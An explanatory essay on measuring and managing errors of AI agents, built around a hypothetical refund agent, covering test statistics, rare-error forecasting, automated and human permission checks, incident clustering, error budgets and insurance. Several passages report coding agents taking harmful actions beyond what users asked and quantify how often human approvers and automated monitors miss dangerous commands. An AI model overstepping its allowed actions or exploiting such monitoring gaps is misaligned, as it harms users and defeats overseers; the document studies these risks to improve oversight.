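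The true value of the repeats lies between these extremes and can be estimated from the study's standard errors. GPT-6 Astra's 10,140 runs measure its average success rate about as precisely as 590 independent runs would, and Kimi K3's runs measure its rate about as precisely as 1,020 would.

Similar test cases weaken the bound that testing can place on an error rate. Suppose a developer produces 3,000 refund requests by changing the names and amounts in 50 templates. If the agent gets either all or none of a template's requests right, the test contains only 50 separate trials, and a test with no errors bounds the error rate at about 6% instead of 0.1%. Even that bound is valid only if the templates are a fair sample of real requests.

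Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether an agent fails on the same cases each time. For each of four of the models, the table gives the number of workflows passed on all, some or none of the 20 runs.

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
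| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra had more than three times as many workflows that it passed on every run. Its failures were also more concentrated, with about 70% of its failed runs coming from the 147 workflows it never passed, compared with 14% from the 31 that Kimi never passed. If a company could recognise the workflows that each model never passed and give them to its staff, Astra would succeed on 82% of its remaining runs and Kimi on 61%.

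Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes the same argument for preferring fixed failures, which a company can identify and guard against. If the agent consistently misreads the rule on opened cosmetics, the shop can correct the cause or send those cases to a clerk. If the agent makes the same number of errors at random, the shop can't single out a kind of request to send to the clerk. Two customers with identical claims could also get different answers, which is hard to defend if one complains.

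When a failure is random, another attempt may succeed. Kimi K3 passed 476 of the workflows at least once, more than any other model. But the company would have to know which attempt was right before any of them took effect. Voting can sometimes help it choose.

Passing 20 test runs in a row is weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. An agent that gets a request wrong 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of passing all 20. For a single workflow, 20 clean runs establish with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 14%.

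### Why reliability can lag behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues treat this kind of repeatability as one of four parts of reliability:

- Consistency: the agent gets similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: it performs as well when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody words the request differently.
- Predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
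- Safety: it rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does.

Researchers tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline tasks, running each task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation had other causes. They also tested five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

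Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on the others. Newer models were better at judging their overall chances of success but not much more consistent. In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations for every model.

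The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers score them. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its runs of a task, its consistency of outcome is (2s − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A very weak agent can therefore score well by failing every time, which leaves its score less room to improve.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, shows this effect. Between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But measured by distance from a perfect score, inaccuracy falls by about 70% and unreliability by about 58%, so the gap between the two improvements is much smaller. This compares agents rather than release dates, so it doesn't refute the finding, but it is a reason for caution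 about the size of the lag.

The consistency score is also of little use for very accurate agents. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 requests five times each. One agent gets a single request wrong all five times, and another gets five different requests wrong once each. Both have an error rate of 0.1%, and their consistency scores are 1.000 and 0.997, a difference so small that the shop would learn more from reading the five errors.

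### Is any agent near 99.9%?

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University told a US government standards body that autonomous operation in critical settings would probably require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, "a threshold that no current agent comes close to meeting". In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, which is a reason to expect slow progress.

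Later results give little reason to revise the statement for difficult, varied tasks. The tracker now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the highest accuracy is 80.0%. It doesn't yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, but neither came near 99.9% in ThinkingBox.

However, these tests provide little evidence about narrow, routine work, and they are too small to confirm a 99.9% success rate even if an agent reached it. If an agent passed all 191 of the Princeton tasks, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.6%. If it passed all 507 ThinkingBox workflows, the bound would be 0.6%. Confirming a 99.9% success rate would take about 3,000 different tasks without an error, and confirming 99.999% would take 300,000.

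Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people may tolerate unpredictable errors if accuracy is high enough, but they reject this argument for high-stakes work until accuracy reaches at least 99.9%. The argument is more plausible for the refund agent, whose errors cost an average of four cents per decision, as long as the errors don't happen together.

### Adding evidence from before the test

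The problem of too few trials is much worse for self-driving cars, the main example used by Zhao and colleagues, who consider a target of one death per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, establishing this rate would take 30 billion miles without a death. When they wrote, Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

Bayesian inference can reduce the number of trials needed by using earlier evidence. The assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate is, called a prior distribution, and then updates it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete distribution, and when a test finds few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they could not justify.

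In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate meets a certain goal. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the shop is 80% confident, before testing, that the refund agent's error rate is at most 0.001%, or one error in five days. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.005%, or one error a day. If the test finds no errors, the worst case puts all of the 80% on a rate of exactly 0.001%, because an agent with a lower rate would be more likely to pass. It puts the other 20% on a rate just above 0.005%, because agents with that rate are the most likely to pass among those that miss the requirement.

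Write θ for the prior confidence, g for the goal and b for the required bound. After n clean trials, the confidence that the agent meets the bound is at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

As n grows, (1 − b)^n shrinks faster than (1 − g)^n, so the confidence rises towards 100%. The table shows how many clean trials the shop would need.

| Confidence before testing that the agent meets the goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the bound |
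|---|---|
| 50% | about 74,000 |
| 80% | about 39,000 |
| 90% | about 19,000 |
| 95% | none |

The first row requires more than the 60,000 trials given by the rule of three, but the comparison is rough because "confidence" means something different in each method. The last row needs no trials because the shop was already 95% confident that the agent met an even stricter goal. The method doesn't require inventing the details of a prior distribution, but it can't show whether the stated confidence is justified.

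Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests that find a few failures. The extension also needs the lowest feasible failure rate as an input, because an extremely good system would be unlikely to fail during the test. Suppose the shop has 80% prior confidence and tests 40,000 refunds. If there are no errors, its confidence rises to about 95%. If there is one error and the lowest feasible rate is one in 10 million, its worst-case confidence falls to about 6%. The shop would need stronger prior evidence or many more trials to regain its confidence after that error.

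For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simulations and on simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check these safety systems by conventional methods if the systems don't rely on machine learning. Engineers can also look at how many similar systems, verified the same way, later turned out to be free of faults.

The shop has good evidence of this kind for only some of the refund agent's behaviour. Inspecting the payment software can justify high confidence in the limits it enforces, but the shop has no comparable way to verify how the language model will interpret a customer's message. Results from an earlier version of the agent could help, and Zhao and colleagues show how to use partial knowledge about whether a new version is better or worse than the old one. But they conclude that some reliability targets will remain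 too high to verify in practice.

### Forecasting errors too rare to see

A test with no errors can include requests that the agent would get wrong once in 100 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance that a particular request produces a given behaviour, which it calls the request's elicitation probability, here written q. It uses these probabilities to predict what will happen with far more requests than it tested.

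Their method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of requests and measure q for each one, either by running it many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
2. Convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Rank the scores. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
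4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the top 1 in n, where n is the number of requests expected in real use, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln q for the riskiest request therefore shrinks by a constant factor.

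Suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests for one kind of error and ranks them by risk. The agent makes the error in 0.1% of runs at the top 1 in 100, and in 1% of runs at the top 1 in 1,000. Between these points, −ln q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches about 2.05 at the top 1 in 100,000. The agent would then make the error in about 13% of runs on the riskiest of 100,000 requests, or five days' work. If the shop had run each of the 1,000 test requests only once, it would probably have seen no errors.

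Repeated runs are therefore used here to estimate each request's error rate, q, and don't count as extra requests as they would in the rule of three. The chance of at least one error in real use is then 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over all the requests, which is the earlier formula with a separate error rate for each request. This chance can be high even if no single request is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get older Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the results for larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

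Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These large misses matter less than they seem to because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

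A factor of ten is a wide margin for a shop that needs to know whether to expect two errors a day or 20. The method seems more useful for warning about rare but serious errors, such as revealing another customer's address, than for deciding how many ordinary errors to allow.

It may also miss errors that the agent always makes on a very rare kind of request. Suppose the agent always mishandles a certain combination of gift card and exchange, which one customer in 50,000 has. A sample of 1,000 requests would have only a 2% chance of including that combination, and the near misses on other requests might not reveal the problem.

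Above all, the forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues varied the number of requests but kept the kind the same. They suggest taking test cases from past use or a small trial release, but attackers can adapt to the model, and ordinary customers' requests change too. A forecast based on November's refund requests could be badly wrong after Christmas, when disputed returns double. Jones and colleagues therefore also propose updating the forecasts after release, using the requests the model actually receives.

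## Catching errors and deciding how many to accept

Someone has to check the agent's real decisions to update a forecast after release. Checking decisions before they take effect can also prevent errors. The number prevented depends on which decisions the shop checks and how often the checker recognises a mistake.

The residual error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong and pass every check. If the agent's error rate is p and a check misses a share m of the errors, the residual error rate is p × m. A check that missed a quarter of the refund agent's errors would leave a residual error rate of 0.025%, or 5 errors a day.

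The share missed includes errors in decisions that nobody reviews. Suppose clerks review a random 2% of refunds, or 400 a day, before the shop issues them. Those 400 contain 0.4 errors on average, so even clerks who recognise every mistake will find only about two every five days, and 98% of errors will be missed. If each review takes a minute and clerks' time costs $20 an hour, the check costs $133 a day and prevents an average of $16 in losses.

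Random review is better for measuring the error rate than for preventing errors. Over a year, the clerks would check 146,000 refunds and find about 146 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16% if errors are independent. To prevent errors, the shop has to check the decisions most likely to be wrong, such as disputed returns, or give every decision a quick check.

### How well people and software catch errors

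Some of the best data on checking come from coding agents, which can ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they examine single commands less closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

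Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands by having a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases. Anthropic's automated check, in which a model reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

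The human testers also added very little to the automated check. The check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

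Anthropic is assessing its own product here and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. A developer protecting a live database or a clerk whose whole job is to review refunds might do better.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison has its own weaknesses, because users weren't assigned to a mode at random and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the sessions.

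According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive sessions on every plan used the automated check by default. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### An automated check on refunds

An earlier test by Anthropic is more relevant to an agent's ordinary mistakes because it used real actions. The check missed 17% of 52 actions in which a coding agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. If a check on the refund agent had the same rates, it would miss about 3 errors and raise about 80 false alarms a day.

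The check works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be a problem, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The table applies both sets of rates to a day's refunds, assuming a clerk resolves each flagged refund correctly in one minute.

| Check | Errors left | False alarms | Loss from errors left | Cost of clerks | Total |
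|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| Fast filter only | 1.3 | 1,698 | $53 | $572 | $625 |
| Both stages | 3.4 | 80 | $136 | $32 | $168 |

The second stage lets through two more errors a day, but it saves far more in clerks' time than those errors cost. If each error cost $4,000 instead of $40, the filter alone would be cheaper, because the extra errors would cost over $8,000 a day.

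The assumption about clerks matters a lot. Only about one flagged refund in six would be a real error, so clerks could get used to approving them. If they caught flagged errors only as often as the testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop about two a day and leave about 18. Claude Code usually avoids this problem by returning a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed. A refund agent could similarly ask the customer for any missing facts.

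These rates are uncertain. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, so the true rate could be between 8% and 30%. The miss rate is probably higher for refunds, because refunding the wrong lamp looks just like refunding the right one, whereas deleting a database looks different from routine work. A shop would have to measure both rates on its own refunds before relying on such a check.

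### How long errors go unnoticed

When an error with a shared cause passes the check, more will follow until somebody notices. In the earlier example of a bad day, a fault caused 220 wrong refunds, costing $8,800. At that rate, the fault would cost about $4,800 over 13 hours and $528,000 over 60 days.

Those were the shortest and longest delays in *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system that ran continuously. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The system had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour, but a person reading its output discovered about 70% of the failures.

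In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote notes in a file that the surrounding software used as a control file. The software then discarded every reply, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked a backup from reaching its disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. In another incident, error messages got into the notes that a model was summarising, and the model sent the user a confident analysis of an industry crisis that had never happened.

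Wu also found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of 15 of the incidents, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them. This suggests that automated checks are much better at catching known faults than new ones.

The 70% figure may not apply elsewhere, because it comes from one system whose unusually attentive owner also wrote the study. Wu left out failures that were immediately obvious, so the reported delays are longer than those for failures in general. But the study also omits any failure still unnoticed when it ended, so the longest delays could exceed 60 days.

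Random review is far more useful against shared faults than against independent errors. On an ordinary day, the shop's 2% sample contains 0.4 errors on average, and it would contain three or more only about three times a year. On a day when a shared fault raises the total to 220 errors, the sample would contain 4.4 on average, and three or more about 81% of the time. If the shop stops the agent whenever reviewers find three errors in a day, it will probably catch the fault on the first day. If reviewers recognise only half the errors, the chance falls to about 38% a day, but the fault would still rarely last more than a week.

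### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, argue that organisations concentrate on making models more accurate and neglect what happens after a model fails. They divide the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H)

P(F) is the chance of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, and E(S | H) is the average severity of that harm. The formula assumes that only failures cause harm and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. If every failure that takes effect does harm, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure gets past the controls.

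For the refund agent, the error rate is 0.1%, the two-stage check misses 17% of errors, and the loss per error is $40. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about 0.7 cents per refund, compared with 4 cents without the check.

The level of automation runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, which measure how far the system decides for itself, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures. An agent whose errors go unnoticed for weeks therefore counts as highly automated, even if a clerk approves every payment.

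Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that decides 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures take effect, which causes 25.5 incidents and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human review cuts that share to 15%, or 4.5 incidents and a loss of $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender saves a net $950,000.

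This result assumes that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 25.9 of the 30 monthly failures would take effect. That is slightly more than in the automated scenario, and the lender would also be paying for the review.

Srivastava and Sah also conclude that highly automated systems should shift spending from accuracy to oversight. The formula alone doesn't support this, because halving any factor halves the expected loss. The money is better spent on whichever factor is cheaper to reduce. Improving oversight may often be cheaper if companies have neglected it, but the study has no cost data.

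The assumption that automation doesn't affect the failure rate is also doubtful. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that high automation may have discouraged testing at Knight Capital, the trading firm whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. They leave testing the framework on real incidents to future work. The formula gives only an average, so 20 independent errors a day would score the same as 220 errors every eleventh day.

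### When to take back control

A company can also change an agent's autonomy while it is working. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this decision with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the current rate, μ is the rate without any recent incidents, and φ is the extra rate caused by an earlier incident at time tᵢ. This extra rate fades over time. If each incident directly causes half an incident on average, those cause a quarter, and so on, so the total is twice what it would be without clustering. If each directly causes three quarters of an incident on average, the total is four times what it would be without clustering.

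Yan and colleagues first tested whether past incidents help predict new ones. In records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks, predictions were better when they used the history of incidents. They call this analysis exploratory, and the coding data they used for testing contained only 52 incidents.

They then trained a controller on a simulated project. It could give control to a person or to the agent, and its score was reduced for the person's time, for checking and for each handover. The controller learned to take control from the agent more readily after a cluster of incidents and to return it after a quiet period. It scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

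The right amount of human control depended heavily on the model's assumptions. When the agent started in charge, the person had control 0.9% of the time with clustering at half its standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength and 73.6% at 1.5 times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard level reduced the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Nobody knows these quantities precisely for real agents, so the model is better for showing which way to adjust than for setting an exact rule.

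The controller also sees each incident as soon as it happens, whereas Wu's incidents went unnoticed for at least 13 hours. Yan and colleagues recognise that delays could let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over, and that this may make steady supervision more valuable.

The rule for returning control may not suit the refund agent either. If one error causes the next, the risk of another fades with time, but an out-of-date returns policy stays wrong until somebody corrects it. After a cluster of wrong refunds, the shop should restore the agent's autonomy once the cause has been found and fixed, not just after a day without new errors.

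### How much loss is worth accepting

No practical amount of checking will remove every error, so the shop has to decide how many it can tolerate. Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk combined. Without insurance, the refund agent easily meets this condition on average. It saves about $6,700 a day in clerks' time, while errors and flagged refunds cost $168 a day with the two-stage check, plus the cost of running the agent.

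The same reasoning applies to people's errors. The UK's public auditor, the NAO, recommends in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that benefit overpayments be cut first to their pre-pandemic level and then to a cost-effective one, rather than to zero. An organisation should add checks only while each extra check prevents more harm than it costs.

The shop can use the yearly loss it will accept to calculate what share of errors its checks must catch. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of $100,000 a year. That is $274 a day, or 6.8 errors at $40 each, so at most 0.034% of its 20,000 daily refunds can still be wrong after checking. If the agent gets 0.1% of refunds wrong, the check may miss up to 34% of those errors. If volume doubles to 40,000 refunds a day at the same error rate, the check may miss only 17%.

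This budget covers only the average. The shop also needs a maximum for its worst days, which depends more on payment limits and on how quickly it notices a fault than on the residual error rate.

### People make mistakes too

A common reply to worries about agents' errors is that people make mistakes too. Government benefits are a useful comparison because officials also decide how much to pay, and the government checks the results.

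The UK's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid claimants by 0.4% of its benefit spending through official error in the year to March 2026, and underpaid them by another 0.4%, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). An official error is a failure to act, a delay or a mistaken assessment by government to which nobody outside government materially contributed. A specialist team estimates the rates by checking a sample of claims.

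The refund agent's $800 of daily losses is about 0.11% of the $700,000 it pays out, roughly a seventh of the department's combined 0.8%. However, this compares an invented rate for the agent with a measured one for the department. Benefit decisions are also harder, since they can depend on income, savings, rent and who lives in a household, and one mistake can affect payments for months. Both figures are shares of money, which can differ greatly from the share of decisions that are wrong.

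Human error rates, like the agent's, vary with the type of case. For Universal Credit, which depends on people's changing circumstances, official error led to overpayments of 0.8% of spending. For the State Pension, the figure was about 0.04%. An agent whose errors led to overpayments of 0.4% of pension spending would match the department's average, but its rate would be about ten times that of the officials who handle pensions now.

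US law sets a tolerance for payment errors in SNAP, the federal food benefit. USDA (2026) reports an error rate of 10.62% in fiscal 2025, compared with the 6% threshold set by Congress. Grocery Dive reports that states above 6% will have to pay at least 5% of their benefit costs from fiscal 2028. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, so a state can't meet the target simply by refusing more people.

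An agent can do more harm than people with the same error rate, partly because it may make more decisions, including some that nobody made before. Pointing out that people also err is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect agent, but those who make this point usually compare error rates, which don't account for the number of decisions.

The other reason is that one agent's errors are more likely to share a cause than errors made by many people. Suppose 42 clerks handle the refunds instead, and each has one bad day in eleven, like the agent in the earlier example. If the clerks' bad days are independent, the team still averages 20 errors a day, but with a standard deviation of about 11 instead of the agent's 63.

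People can share errors too, especially when they rely on the same records. From 1978 to 2010, a UK scheme protected the State Pension of people with caring responsibilities at home, but some people's records omit years they were entitled to. These omissions are still the main error within the largest category of State Pension underpayments. So the agent's disadvantage is smaller than the example suggests. The shop may also be able to correct an agent's instructions faster than it could retrain 42 clerks. A fair comparison of the agent and the clerks would include total harm on ordinary days, harm on bad days and recovery time.

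### Targets per decision and per hour

Safety engineers have long had to decide how often a system may fail. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis*, the standard measures these levels by a target chance of failure on each demand for functions that act only when needed, and by a target rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate continuously.

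| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, applies the per-demand target to systems that have to act no more than once a year and the hourly target to the rest. The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year, since a 10% chance of failure per demand is then about one failure per 88,000 hours, close to the upper limit on the hourly failure rate for level 1.

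At higher volumes, a target per decision can be misleading. The refund agent's error rate of 0.1% would qualify for level 2 on the per-demand scale. But at about 833 decisions an hour, the agent makes 0.83 errors an hour, more than 80,000 times the upper hourly limit for level 1. To meet that limit, it could get only about one refund in 83 million wrong.

These limits are meant for failures that could injure or kill people, so a shop whose errors cost $40 each has no reason to adopt them. It can still use the method, which is to decide how often a harm can be tolerated and then work out how much protection that requires. The refund agent makes 7,300 errors a year and the $100,000 budget allows 2,500, so the check has to reduce errors by a factor of about 2.9. A check that misses 17% of errors reduces them by a factor of 5.9, which is enough.

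Adding a second check helps less than you would expect from multiplying the miss rates, because both checks can fail for the same reason. IEC 61508 accounts for this with a common-cause factor, the fraction of failures that affect both components. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives an example with two valves, either of which can stop the flow. At the example's failure rates, one valve would fail about once in 105 demands. Two independent valves would both fail about once in 8,200 demands, but if 10% of failures are shared, both would fail about once in 950.

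The studies of similar models suggested that language models may share far more than 10% of their errors. The valve calculation also covers random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate from long experience with similar parts. No comparable record exists of how often a language model misreads a returns policy, so a shop that quoted a safety level for its agent would be claiming more precision than it had.

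### What insurance adds

An insurer can take on losses that a company couldn't easily bear alone, but it needs to know how large they are likely to be. Xu and colleagues compared premiums based only on the agent product with premiums based on the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did. In their simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, the second method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569.

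The researchers used their own rules to calculate each loss in the portfolio from the customer's circumstances and the agent's actions. The more detailed premium uses the same information, so some of the improvement was built in. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the sizes of the losses. The result supports collecting detailed records, but it doesn't show that insurers can already price coverage for agents to within a few hundred dollars.

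Accurate premiums also did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only determines who pays, but preventive controls did. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, with losses again estimated by rules, a control policy that stepped in when the expected saving exceeded the cost of stepping in reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. It reviewed 18.8% of the tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to review 51.3% for similar protection.

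An insurance premium that rises with losses on the worst days would give the refund shop a reason to prevent shared faults. Suppose the expected loss is $800 a day, and the daily premium is 120% of that plus 30% of the average loss on the worst 5% of days. The premium is about $1,320 if the agent's errors are independent and about $3,700 if they all fall on one day in eleven. A shop that could show it detects faults within three hours should pay much less than $3,700.

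Xu and colleagues think that only agents with a defined role and limited permissions are insurable, because an insurer needs comparable past cases. The refund agent would qualify, but selling the same cover to more shops might not make the insurer much safer. Suppose that a faulty model update affects every customer at once with probability q. However many policies the insurer sells, the variance of the average claim can't fall below

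q(1 − q) × (average claim with the fault − average claim without it)²

If the fault has a 1% chance of occurring in a given month and raises each shop's average claim by $250,000, the standard deviation of the average claim stays at about $25,000 even as the insurer adds shops. With 1,000 shops, the insurer would face a 1% chance each month of about $250 million in extra claims. It would need to cap its total payout for such faults, exclude them or pass some of the risk to another insurer.
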